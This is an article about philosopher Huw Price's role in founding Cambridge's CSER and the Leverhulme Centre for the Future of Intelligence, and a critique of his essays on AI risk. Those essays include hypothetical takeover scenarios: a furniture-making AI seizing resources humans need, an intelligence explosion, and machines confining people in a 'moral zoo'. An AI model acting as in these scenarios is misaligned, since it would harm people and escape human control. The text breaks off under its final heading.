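# Huw Price and the Founding of Cambridge's Two Centres on Existential Risk and AI

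## How did a philosopher of time come to co-found a centre on human extinction?

Huw Price is an Australian philosopher of science who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge from 2011 to 2020. His academic work is mostly about time, causation and truth, but he also helped start two research centres on the dangers of new technology. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. From 2016 to 2021 he was the first academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which works on AI.

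Little in Price's earlier career points towards work on human extinction. According to his curriculum vitae (Price, 2022), he studied pure mathematics and philosophy, took a master's degree in mathematics at Oxford and finished a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy in 1981. He taught at the University of Sydney from 1989, left for a chair in Edinburgh in 2001, and directed Sydney's Centre for Time from 2002 to 2012. His book *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996) is about the old puzzle of why so many physical processes run in only one direction in time when the basic laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future. The other strand of his work is a form of pragmatism, which explains a notion such as truth more by how people use it with each other than by what it might stand for. His publication list contains nothing on technological risk from before 2012.

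An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent catastrophe. CSER's founders began with a narrower category, which Price (2013) described in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, as catastrophic risks that are "our fault", in the sense that they arise from human technologies. Asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions could also wipe people out, but Price thought that scientists had studied these natural dangers fairly well and that they were arguably minor next to the technological ones. The founders chose to focus on the risks they thought were most neglected.

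The danger that first drew Price in was the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, proposed the idea in 1965. If people built a machine that was better than they are at designing machines, it could design a better successor, which could do the same again. Each round would improve the ability that drives the next, and human intelligence could soon be far behind. Good was hopeful and thought human survival depended on building such a machine. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER, it began with Good's prediction and then asked whether accelerating technology might instead cause human extinction.

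### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011 Price was about to take up the Cambridge chair. At a conference in Copenhagen he shared a taxi to dinner with Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that he started the conversation because he was sitting next to a founder of Skype and thought he had better talk to him. He asked what Tallinn did these days. Tallinn replied that he spent a lot of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI, and that he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. (Price has added, in fairness, that Tallinn was not always so gloomy.)

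Price already knew of Good's idea, but he had never met anyone who treated it as a pressing concern, and he had not expected such a person to come from the software business.

*Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), posted on the physicist's blog Backreaction on 31 August, helps to date the episode. It describes a talk that Tallinn had given the day before at the Copenhagen conference of FQXi, which funds research on foundational questions in physics. Tallinn had told the audience that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he feared it would wipe them out. The physicist was unconvinced, because copying the brain's neurons and synapses seemed much easier than making a machine that ran stably for long enough to learn how the world works. The post treats the subject half as a game, and the physicist admitted to not taking it very seriously,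 but allowed in the comments that Tallinn was raising a good point. One blog post cannot show what physicists in general thought, but it gives a fair idea of the polite amusement Tallinn faced.

### Bringing Tallinn and Rees together

Price already knew someone in Cambridge with similar worries. Rees was Astronomer Royal, master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, and his book *Our Final Century* (2003) had dealt with catastrophic risks. In a 1996 review of *Time's Arrow* for The Times, he had called Price a philosopher "with a real grasp of fundamental physics". Price's work on time therefore contributed indirectly to what followed, by earning him Rees's respect and presumably by bringing him to a physics conference in Copenhagen.

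Price wrote in the New York Times essay that it occurred to him he might be useful as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles. He also noticed how well this suited his new job, since Bertrand Russell had spent his last years campaigning against the danger of nuclear war.

By Hebden's account, Price met Tallinn privately soon after the taxi ride, then spoke to Rees after arriving in Cambridge, and the two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there. The three men met on that visit and agreed to establish the centre. Hebden does not date the lecture, but it was probably the one that the university's Centre for Science and Policy hosted at Corpus Christi College on 1 February 2012 (CSaP, 2012).

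Tallinn called that lecture "The intelligence stairway". On each step, some process produces an agent with more power over the future than the process itself has. Self-replicating molecules started evolution, evolution produced humans, and human technology now shapes the planet faster than evolution does. A machine cleverer than its makers would be the next step, and humans would lose control. Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, reported that Tallinn thought such a machine was most likely to appear by accident, through a bug in a program, and that he wanted regulation to prevent this. Tallinn conceded that nobody knew the probability but argued that it was above zero and therefore deserved attention. That argument is weak without a further premise about how much is at stake, because almost anything has a probability above zero.

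In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) dated the first plans for CSER slightly later, to conversations among the three founders and others in spring 2012. In one, he remarked to Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. From then on they saw the centre partly as a way to offset that reputation by lending Cambridge's good name to neglected subjects.

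Price dates CSER's existence, at least online, from the launch of its website in June 2012. That August, he and Tallinn published an essay, CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), which they opened by asking whether people should handle AI as they would a suspicious package.

### What each founder brought

Tallinn's donation set up the centre, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, and Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* put his initial outlay at close to $200,000. At an anniversary panel that CSER (2021) wrote up, Tallinn said that the study of existential risk had problems with funding, talent and reputation in 2011. He said academics would not risk their careers on the subject until somebody had dealt with these problems.

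Rees could help a great deal with reputation. He had also been concerned with catastrophic risks for much longer than the other two, having joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, in the 1980s. For years he had pressed Cambridge to take up major policy questions. Hebden credits his influence for how quickly CSER expanded beyond AI to synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

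Price's contribution is harder to quantify. He made the introduction, held a senior post in the university that was to house the centre, and considered how the centre would look to outsiders. He told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness.

The three had different worries. Tallinn was concerned mainly about AI, and Rees about biology. In *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, a 2015 interview in Scientific American, Rees ranked "bioerror and bioterror" highest among the risks of the next 10 to 20 years. The pioneers of molecular biology had agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, but by 2015 the field was more global, competitive and commercial, and Rees expected formal rules to be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. On AI, he said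 only that experts disagreed widely, with some expecting human-level machines before the middle of the century and others thinking the prospect very remote.

Price stood somewhere between them. He had seen no strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism, but no good grounds for confidence either. He had also noticed that people who thought the subject was important disagreed about nearly every part of it. A Cambridge zoologist told him that designer bacteria were the real worry and that AI risk seemed comparatively far-fetched.

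This disagreement probably helped. A centre for AI risk alone would have depended entirely on the topic that scientists in 2012 found easiest to laugh at, whereas nobody could call pandemics or climate change silly. But the founders also disagreed about what the centre was for. Tallinn recalled that one of the three wanted strong links with the British government, one wanted to raise the topic's impact in the world, and one wanted "hardcore" academic thinking. CSER's write-up does not identify which founder wanted which, and the centre's mission statement is an attempt to combine all three aims.

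### The announcement and the robots

On Sunday 25 November 2012, the university announced a proposed centre for "extinction-level" risks, from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change and AI. Most of the announcement was about AI. It mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it quoted Price on a possible "Pandora's box" moment with artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. It also repeated the taxi story in a slightly stronger form than Price used two months later, saying that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, felt *more* likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

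In a sober Associated Press story, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), Price said that intelligence would probably escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next. Humans would then risk depending on machines that were not malicious but "whose interests don't include us". He compared the danger to what humans have done to other animals by spreading across the planet and using up the resources they need. In the university's announcement, he gave the example of the gorilla, which is dying out because people change its environment to suit themselves, not because they bear it ill will. Price accepted that many people thought the concern "flakey", but he argued that it was dangerous to dismiss the risks when nobody knew how serious they were or when they might arrive. He wanted to move the subject into "the respectable scientific community".

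Other outlets focused on robots. The BBC's headline on 26 November was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied". The same day, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) cited the BBC's report and said the centre would examine a robot takeover, "Terminator style", before adding that it would also cover biotechnology and climate change. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* described a centre for "Terminator studies", as did Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for ‘terminator studies’* (2012), an Indian newspaper's version of a Daily Mail story. Both then listed AI as one of four threats, alongside climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

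The Terminator was a poor choice of illustration because the machines in those films hate people and hunt them down, and Price had told reporters that malice was not the problem. A writer on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics collected that week's headlines and attributed the coverage to the contrast between staid old Cambridge and wild future threats, picture editors' preference for images everybody already knows, and outlets copying one another with a little more distortion each time. The Next Web's use of the BBC and the Millennium Post's use of the Daily Mail fit that account well.

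Some of the newspapers' material came from the university's own announcement. One headline in the blogger's collection combined a reference to Pandora with the claim that "you're more likely to die from robots than cancer", both taken from the announcement. The headline left out that the claim was Tallinn's and described how he felt in his pessimistic moments.

The same blogger also saw a real question behind the jokes about when a strange risk deserves research. If experts disagreed about whether a nearby asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay to find out, but nobody would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. The blogger thought many readers treated the risk from machine intelligence like the risk from demons without checking whether experts did the same. In fact, the experts were divided. This is a better argument than Price's remark to the Associated Press, because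 ignorance about a risk is a reason to study it only if somebody competent thinks the risk might be real.

Rees returned to the problem of publicity in *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), a CSER editorial in *Science*. He wrote that sensational science stories and end-of-the-world films were so common that it might be hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. He granted that some of the scenarios might be science fiction.

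### Which date counts as the founding?

CSER has more than one founding date. *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to Britain's 2021 assessment of research, gives November 2012. The centre was announced that month, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later its executive director, joined in the same month to build it up.

People who wrote about CSER at the time described it as planned, not yet founded. The university called the centre "proposed", and the Associated Press reported that it would launch the following year. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan 2012), in New Scientist, described the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk as an initiative that "wants to create a centre". In his essay of January 2013, Price still wrote that the three men were working together "to establish" CSER, and the note at its foot introduced him as a co-founder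 of the project to do so. Yet his curriculum vitae dates his term as CSER's founding academic director from 2012, and CSER marked its tenth anniversary in December 2021, counting from the year of the taxi ride, 2011.

These dates hardly conflict, because they mark different stages of the same process. The conversation in the taxi took place in 2011, and the agreement, the website and the announcement followed in 2012. A working research centre took much longer. When Hebden's article came out in April 2015, CSER was still a network of people without its own premises, and its first three postdoctoral researchers were due to be in place by that summer.

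## What did Price do as academic director, and what followed?

Price's CV lists him as CSER's academic director until 2018, so for about two years he held that post, his post at CFI and his Cambridge chair at the same time. Other people ran the centres day to day, and he kept publishing on quantum physics and pragmatism throughout.

At CSER this was mainly Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director. When he joined, the centre had a website and very little money. He told Hebden that people wrongly think a university "just gives you money" if you set up a centre with famous names. He raised the money for CSER's first postdoctoral researchers from grants and private donors, and they started work in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

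Price's role was to set the centre's direction and speak for it. He told Hebden that CSER's overall goal was to write a kind of manual for managing these risks. He imagined a network of small projects that would listen to experts' worries, work out when a danger might arrive, and reduce the uncertainty where they could. He thought even a small reduction would help.

Before it had researchers, CSER mostly brought experts together. In September 2014 it co-organised a meeting on existential risk with Germany, whose scientific attaché had approached the centre a year earlier. In March 2015 it started a seminar series with a debate about experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The topic suited CSER because competent people disagreed about how to handle a small chance of enormous harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, combined the low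 chance of a laboratory accident with the size of the pandemic that might follow, which could kill more than a billion people. He concluded that a year of this work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of the original H5N1 study, replied that without such research nobody would know which mutations mattered or whether to spend millions on preparing for a natural outbreak.

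### The Templeton grant

In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave a much larger sum, £1.7 million, for Managing Extreme Technological Risk, a project on potentially catastrophic risks from new technology. The grant ran until 2018 and had four lead investigators: Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Ó hÉigeartaigh called it CSER's main project. He said that Dasgupta and Bill Sutherland guided its work on the loss of species, and that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on superintelligence, was an adviser. One part of the project dealt with the culture of science, a subject close to Price's interests.

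It is hard to tell how much each of the four did to win the money. Price may have helped simply because the foundation knew him. It was already paying £760,000 for a project on quantum physics and statistical mechanics that he shared with two Oxford researchers.

### Why Cambridge set up a second centre

On 3 December 2015 Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had given £10 million for a new centre on AI. The trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking" and chose four centres. The other three, at Dundee, Liverpool and Sheffield, were to study forensic science, new materials and climate change. The Cambridge grant was worth about $15 million, 50% more than the entire grants programme for research on the future of AI that Elon Musk had funded that January.

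According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the proposal came out of CSER and the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), a Cambridge centre that supports work across disciplines. Price said that nobody could have put together something so ambitious without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". The University of Cambridge's press release (2015) also credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to develop the proposal for the new centre, which Price led.

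CFI was to be a stand-alone centre that worked closely with CSER. The announcements do not explain why CSER could not have used the money to expand its own AI programme. One reason is probably that the Leverhulme scheme funds whole centres, each with a named director and its own research agenda. The other is CFI's broader subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that CFI would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. It would also study nearer problems, such as weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and what kinds of intelligence there could be.

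CSER studied catastrophes from any source, while CFI studied only AI but covered nearly everything it might do, good or bad. Price's tone changed too. In 2012 he had talked to reporters about Pandora's box, but in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an article for a philosophy of science newsletter, he described CFI's goal as making the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades. That goal presumably made the centre easier for computer scientists to join. CFI's first deputy director was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering and a specialist in machine learning.

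Ó hÉigeartaigh was also pleased because he thought a decade of secure funding would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field, which Tallinn had said was nearly impossible in 2011. He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts, and said the first priority was to find an executive director. The job went to Stephen Cave, who had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had worked as a British diplomat on treaty negotiations, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Stephen Cave*.

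CFI opened in October 2016 with three partner universities. Bostrom led the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Price organised the research into projects, each with an academic leader and usually one or more postdocs. There were ten by the time he wrote his newsletter article. Some were technical, such as those on how to align AI reliably with human values or how to make a machine learning system's decisions understandable to people. Others belonged to the humanities and social sciences, including one on AI and democracy and one on the stories people tell about AI. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, because each would draw in researchers from fields that had not thought about AI.

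### Did the Leverhulme grant last five years or ten?

The £10 million grant appears to have been for ten years, although Price's CV dates it 2016–2021. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) wrote in its newsletter that it would fund each of the first centres with up to £10 million over 10 years. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "a full 10 years", and Price himself called it a ten-year grant in the newsletter article. The University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call*, which invited applications for a later round of the scheme, set a limit of £1 million a year, and at that rate a centre needs ten years to receive £10 million.

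The years listed for the grant on Price's CV exactly match his time as academic director. He wrote the CV in early 2022, a few months after stepping down, so the dates almost certainly show how long he was responsible for the grant rather than how long the money lasted.

### Decision theory and the visits to China

Price also had his own research project at CFI, on decision theory and AI. Decision theory deals with how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Price had worked on it since the 1980s, and his 1986 paper "Against causal decision theory" took a side in the field's best-known dispute.

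The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. An extremely good predictor of your choices offers you two boxes. The open box contains a thousand pounds, and the closed box contains a million, but only if the predictor expected you to take just that one. According to causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice now cannot change what is already in the closed box. Its opponents point out that people who take only the closed box end up rich.

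No human has ever faced such a predictor, but a computer program could, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it beforehand and see what it chooses. This is probably the easiest way to see why an old philosophical dispute might matter to AI designers.

Price wrote three papers on decision theory with the philosopher Yang Liu between 2018 and 2019. Two of them concern whether an agent can sensibly assign a probability to its own choice while still deciding. In 2021 Price, Liu and Stephan Hartmann edited "Decision Theory and the Future of AI", a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

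That issue is the only publication about AI that Price lists on his CV from his years as a director, but the CV is incomplete. His CSER profile page, *Huw Price*, also lists a 2018 paper on how to compare AI with other kinds of intelligence, which he wrote with fifteen colleagues, including Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The CV also omits his newspaper and magazine essays. Still, most of his academic writing in these years was about other subjects, and his main contribution to the field was building institutions where others could work on it.

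Price's contacts in China were fairly slight. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, interviewed him in Beijing in February 2019 about technology and the future of humanity. Fudan University in Shanghai named him its Dewey Lecturer for 2021, but Covid forced a postponement. Its press also planned a translation of one of his books on pragmatism. John Dewey was an American pragmatist, so the Fudan invitation probably owed more to Price's philosophy than to his work on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has worked more with China on AI. He runs projects on AI governance with Chinese research leaders and co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference, according to SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a speaker's profile from a conference in Singapore.

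### Who did the work that Cambridge took credit for?

The fullest list of CSER's achievements is the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 research assessment. Universities receive public money partly on the basis of these submissions, so Cambridge had a strong incentive to present CSER's influence as generously as possible. It counted two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors. There is little reason to doubt these numbers, but they measure activity, and the claims about influence need more care.

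The best-supported claim concerns Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, co-wrote a paper recommending an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal body of MPs and peers from different parties. CSER researchers then set one up with politicians and hosted its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research. The coordinator is not a neutral witness, but the order of events makes the claim plausible. The group held five events in Parliament on technological risk, and Simon Beard of CSER wrote the report on them. Lord Bird, who became the group's co-chair in 2019, also credited CSER with his campaign for a law to protect future generations.

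The second claim is about *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, CSER's Shahar Avin and others, which grew out of a workshop CSER held with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report described how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, and suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. In early 2019 OpenAI held back some of its results. The university presented this as OpenAI following CSER's recommendation, but its supporting testimony came from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and other groups, not from OpenAI. The report may well have influenced the decision, but OpenAI could also have had its own reasons.

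The university overstated its case most with the Vatican. In May 2014 Dasgupta co-organised a workshop there on sustainability and urged the Pope to talk about climate change. The resulting report partly informed the Pope's encyclical on the environment a year later. Dasgupta's work was impressive, but he is an economist, and CSER did not yet have any postdocs. The case study went to the assessment's philosophy panel, which may be why the university attributed all the impact it described to research by "CSER philosophers".

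The case study lists Price first among the staff, but none of the six publications it cites is his, and the university did not connect him with any particular result. He had helped to start and fund the centre, while his colleagues wrote the reports and dealt with the politicians.

### Retirement, Bonn and Frankfurt

Price retired from the Bertrand Russell chair in 2020, and Alexander Bird succeeded him that October. Price remained academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) until October 2021. CFI says he still chairs its strategy group. In January 2019 he had joined the first board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and he still listed the position as current in 2022.

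That year the University of Bonn made him Distinguished Professor Emeritus at its Center for Science and Thought. The evidence suggests that he stayed in Cambridge rather than moving to Germany. He has been an emeritus fellow of Trinity College since 2020, and he gave Trinity as his address on the CV that lists the Bonn title. The University of Bonn's *Huw Price* lists an office and an email address for him at Bonn, but its only information on lectures and seminars is a notice that Bonn will announce them.

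In 2024 Price won a Humboldt Research Award, which Germany's Humboldt Foundation uses to bring established foreign scholars to work with German colleagues. The person who nominated him expected collaborations on pragmatism, the foundations of physics, and "science and risk". His host was Christine Tiefensee at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, rather than someone at Bonn, and the foundation gives his address as Cambridge. Bonn therefore looks like an additional affiliation for a retired professor still based in Cambridge.

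Readers may still find out-of-date pages that present Price as the current head of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The Australian Council of Learned Academies' *Professor Huw Price* lists him as both academic director and Bertrand Russell Professor, as does the note under his newsletter article. A 2024 copy of CFI's home page also quoted him under both titles.

### The two centres in 2026

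Cave now holds Price's old post of academic director at CFI, although it is unclear whether he took over immediately in 2021. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, has joined as executive director, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced in *Dr Rachel Adams*. Google DeepMind hired CFI's associate director, Henry Shevlin, as a philosopher from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

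CFI opened in October 2016, so its first ten years ended in October 2026, and it is not clear whether the Leverhulme Trust has renewed or extended its grant. A University of Cambridge fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invites donations from philanthropists and companies. It lists Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer lists Oxford.

CSER has changed leaders more often. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in July 2023. Connelly left in January 2025, after eighteen months, although the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with dangerous technologies, had funded the post for five years. In the institute's grant record, *University of Cambridge* (2023), CSER acknowledged that it could not have recruited a director without this support. The record shows a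 recommended $1 million for the centre. More than ten years after Tallinn's first donation, CSER still depended on outside money for its most senior post.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In May 2026 she and her colleagues launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, as the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh has returned to working on AI and directs a joint CSER and CFI programme on its risks and governance.

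In November 2023 Cambridge brought the two centres, along with a third centre, which develops AI, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in its School of Arts and Humanities. Cave was its first director and is now co-director. The institute does both research and teaching. When it opened, CFI's master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year, and the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* described the course as the first such degree in Britain.

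## What has Price argued about the danger from AI?

Price has made his case about AI mostly in short essays for general readers. He and Tallinn wrote the first, *Artificial intelligence*, for The Conversation in August 2012, three months before Cambridge announced CSER. They attributed most of the argument to unnamed "pessimists", which let them present an alarming view without fully endorsing it.

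The pessimists point out that nature has already produced human-level intelligence. People who doubt human-level AI have to explain away brains, just as those who doubted that heavy machines could fly had to explain away birds. Computing power was doubling every two years, and machines had overtaken people at chess and trivia games. Price and Tallinn compared human ability to a horizontal line and AI to a steeply rising curve, and wrote that the two "seem destined to intersect".

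This is the weakest part of the essay. Rising curves often flatten, and chess, speech recognition and philosophy may not lie on one curve. Price and Tallinn admitted that nobody knew the size of the gap. They took one possible date, the middle of this century, from a study of when scientists might be able to copy a human brain in a computer, but AI has since advanced by a different route.

The rest of the essay holds up better. Price and Tallinn thought that which fields computers took over mattered more than how many, and that the most important one to watch was programming, because Good's intelligence explosion could start there. They argued that people value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history that they share with other animals but not with software. They therefore saw no reason to expect a machine to share these values by default, or to be hostile, since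 hostility is an animal emotion too. The pessimists were worried about the indifference that Price described to reporters that November.

Price and Tallinn said little about the people who build the machines. A chess program tries to win because somebody designed it to, so its goals are hardly a matter of chance. The harder question is whether designers can specify what people value well enough, and Price did not discuss that properly until 2018.

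### The mountain

In January 2013 Price gave his own version of the argument in the New York Times. He said he had no great expertise in AI and was less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he thought humans were nearing "one of the most significant moments in our entire history".

One of the three propositions in his argument is that human intelligence is highly contingent. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a birth canal, survives a dangerous life and runs on limited energy, and it had to start from existing animals. (Price put the energy at about 1,000 calories a day, though the 20 watts he gave in 2016 come to roughly 400. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) Without those limits, minds could presumably be quite different, and perhaps much better.

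The next proposition is that this accidental product is nevertheless essential to people, that it more or less makes them who they are and accounts for their success. Price compared it to a Mount Fuji on which hundreds of generations have lived. Its height lets them dominate the landscape, and they hardly notice its shape because it has never changed.

Finally, technology is likely to offer ways around the biological limits, either by altering human minds or through machines that do what brains do, but faster and better. The mountain might then change shape, or higher ones might rise beside it. Price was not sure who "we" would be afterwards. Humans might live under superior machines, extend their own minds, or turn into something no longer human.

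He expected most resistance to the idea that machines could equal or surpass human intelligence, and he answered three objections to it.

Some critics say that the claim is unclear because nobody has defined intelligence. Price gave the pragmatist's reply that we should ask what intelligence does rather than what it is. Humans are unusually good at controlling their environment, and if machines become better at it, the worry applies whether or not anyone calls them intelligent. This reply was well received on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years. In the thread *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, one member noted that the philosopher David Chalmers had already stated the argument for an intelligence explosion without mentioning intelligence. Chalmers's argument requires only a self-amplifying capacity that people can give a machine more of than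 they have themselves, and whose growth affects something they care about.

Other critics think human minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price replied that even if no computer ever wrote philosophy or appreciated the sublime, it might still control the planet more effectively than people do. He imagined an automated factory that has the simple goal of making IKEA furniture and works out that it could make vastly more by seizing resources humans need to survive. People who worry about such cases call these machines "dumb optimizers", but "dumb" can only describe the goal, because a factory would have to be extremely clever to take those resources from billions of unwilling people.

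The remaining objection was that AI had often failed to live up to its hype. Price had a two-part answer, which he also used against the claim that minds are special. In one part, which he called "the blow to the head", he argued that whatever tricks biology used to produce human intelligence are inside the skull, where scientists can inspect them, and that anyone who understood them would know, at least in principle, how to reproduce them. In the other, "the blow from below", he asked how far AI could get towards human intelligence, and whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever critics drew the line, Price asked them what biology does next that no machine could do.

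The blow to the head is a good reason to think that human-level AI is physically possible, but it doesn't show how soon it could be built. Price conceded that people might be unable to build it for the foreseeable future, or that biology might already have reached some fundamental maximum, but he asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on it. The blow from below is less convincing, because a critic who cannot say where a limit lies may still be right that there is one. AI has also not gained abilities in the same order as evolution produced them. By 2012 machines could beat grandmasters at chess, but no robot could look after itself as well as a shrew.

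### How much does the argument establish?

If all three propositions are true, humans may lose the advantage that has made them dominant, with no precedent in their history for what happens next. That would be an enormous change, but not necessarily a bad one. To explain why it is a cause for concern, Price added that he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would survive the transition in reasonable shape. His argument depends heavily on this premise, which is about missing evidence and is compatible with a 1% or a 50% chance of disaster.

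Price gave no date either, only "some point over the horizon", because the propositions don't cover how fast technology is moving. They also don't cover what the machines would want, so by this argument humans would lose their position even to very kind machines. In both the furniture factory and the 2012 essay, the reason to expect harm is the machines' indifference to humans. One LessWrong reader praised Price for this point, since most newspaper articles on the subject assumed that a dangerous machine had to be malicious.

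Intelligence and control are less closely linked than Price suggested. By his own account, the human brain has stayed much the same for thousands of years, while human control over nature has recently grown enormously. Something other than brainpower must explain that growth, and the obvious candidates are writing, science, tools and large organisations, all of which accumulate. Price allowed in parentheses that "cultural inheritance may well play a role too". It surely plays a very large one, so a machine with a better mind would not automatically have more control. But a machine could learn from the same libraries, and people might put it in charge of the same organisations. A slow takeover therefore remains possible, although a rapid one is less likely.

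Price ended with Tallinn's comparison to seat belts, which people sensibly wear even though accidents are rare and a belt occasionally makes things worse. The comparison suited Price's case for a research centre in 2013, because a research centre, like a seat belt, costs almost nothing by government standards. Holding back a valuable technology would cost far more, and anyone asked to pay for that could reasonably want a better idea of the risk than Price's argument provides.

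### The Machinocene and the moral zoo

Three years later Price was running CFI and had more to say about AI's benefits. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, an essay first published in the magazine Aeon, Price (2016) wrote that AI might solve many practical problems that defeat "our own limited brains". He reported that most AI specialists thought human-level machines more likely than not within the century, and suggested that future generations might live in the "Machinocene", an age that machines shape as humans have shaped the present one.

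Price also explained why AI was likely to keep advancing, which he had not done in 2013. AI had become useful enough to attract huge investment, which he correctly expected to continue and probably accelerate.

Price borrowed another image from Tallinn to argue that safety was not enough. If humanity set off into space in a fleet of giant ships, the ships would have to be safe and the passengers would need food, but someone would also have to work out where the fleet was going. Price thought people knew of some regions to avoid and very little else. He also thought they had to get it right the first time, and that the job was too big for any single institution, company or nation. He welcomed the new Partnership on AI, which Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had formed, but he did not explain how humanity's "obvious common interest" would prevail over the commercial competition he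 had just described.

In 2018 Price wrote *Living with artificial intelligence* with Karina Vold, a philosopher who worked with him at CFI on the nature of agents and persons. They argued that aligning AI with human values could be a poor way to make it safe, because humans are "far from reliably human-friendly". People are tribal, they wrote, and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. A superintelligent machine with the same failings would amplify them, and even its owners could not trust it once it had learned that some suffering does not matter. They concluded that machines would have to be morally better than people as well as cleverer.

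Price and Vold saw two difficulties. One, the "getting started" problem, is how to tell the machines what to look for when people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The 2012 essay had skipped this question about designers. Price and Vold thought that clever machines would be good at finding the moral high ground, but only after someone had pointed them towards it.

The "destination" problem arises if that works. Machines that keep to the moral high ground might discourage people from leaving it, for example by taking away their freedom to favour their own group. Some such losses are progress, such as the loss of the freedom to keep slaves. But the machines might do it so smoothly that nobody noticed the limits, and people would end up in what Price and Vold called "a well-curated moral zoo". Their more ordinary example was an AI that allocates resources in a health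 service. It might be fairer and more efficient than the present system, but somebody would have to specify its goals correctly, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

Price and Vold concluded from this that anyone who gives machines general intelligence will have to give them moral authority too. The health service example does not support that conclusion. A hospital could use an AI's recommendations and leave the final decision to a committee of doctors, which would give the machine influence without authority. Price and Vold would presumably reply that the committee is as tribal and fallible as everyone else. That worry is fair, but it shows only that human control is risky, and they had just argued that giving machines moral authority is risky as well.

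### The pause letter and the dispute with *Nature*

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists Price among the signatories of a March 2023 open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

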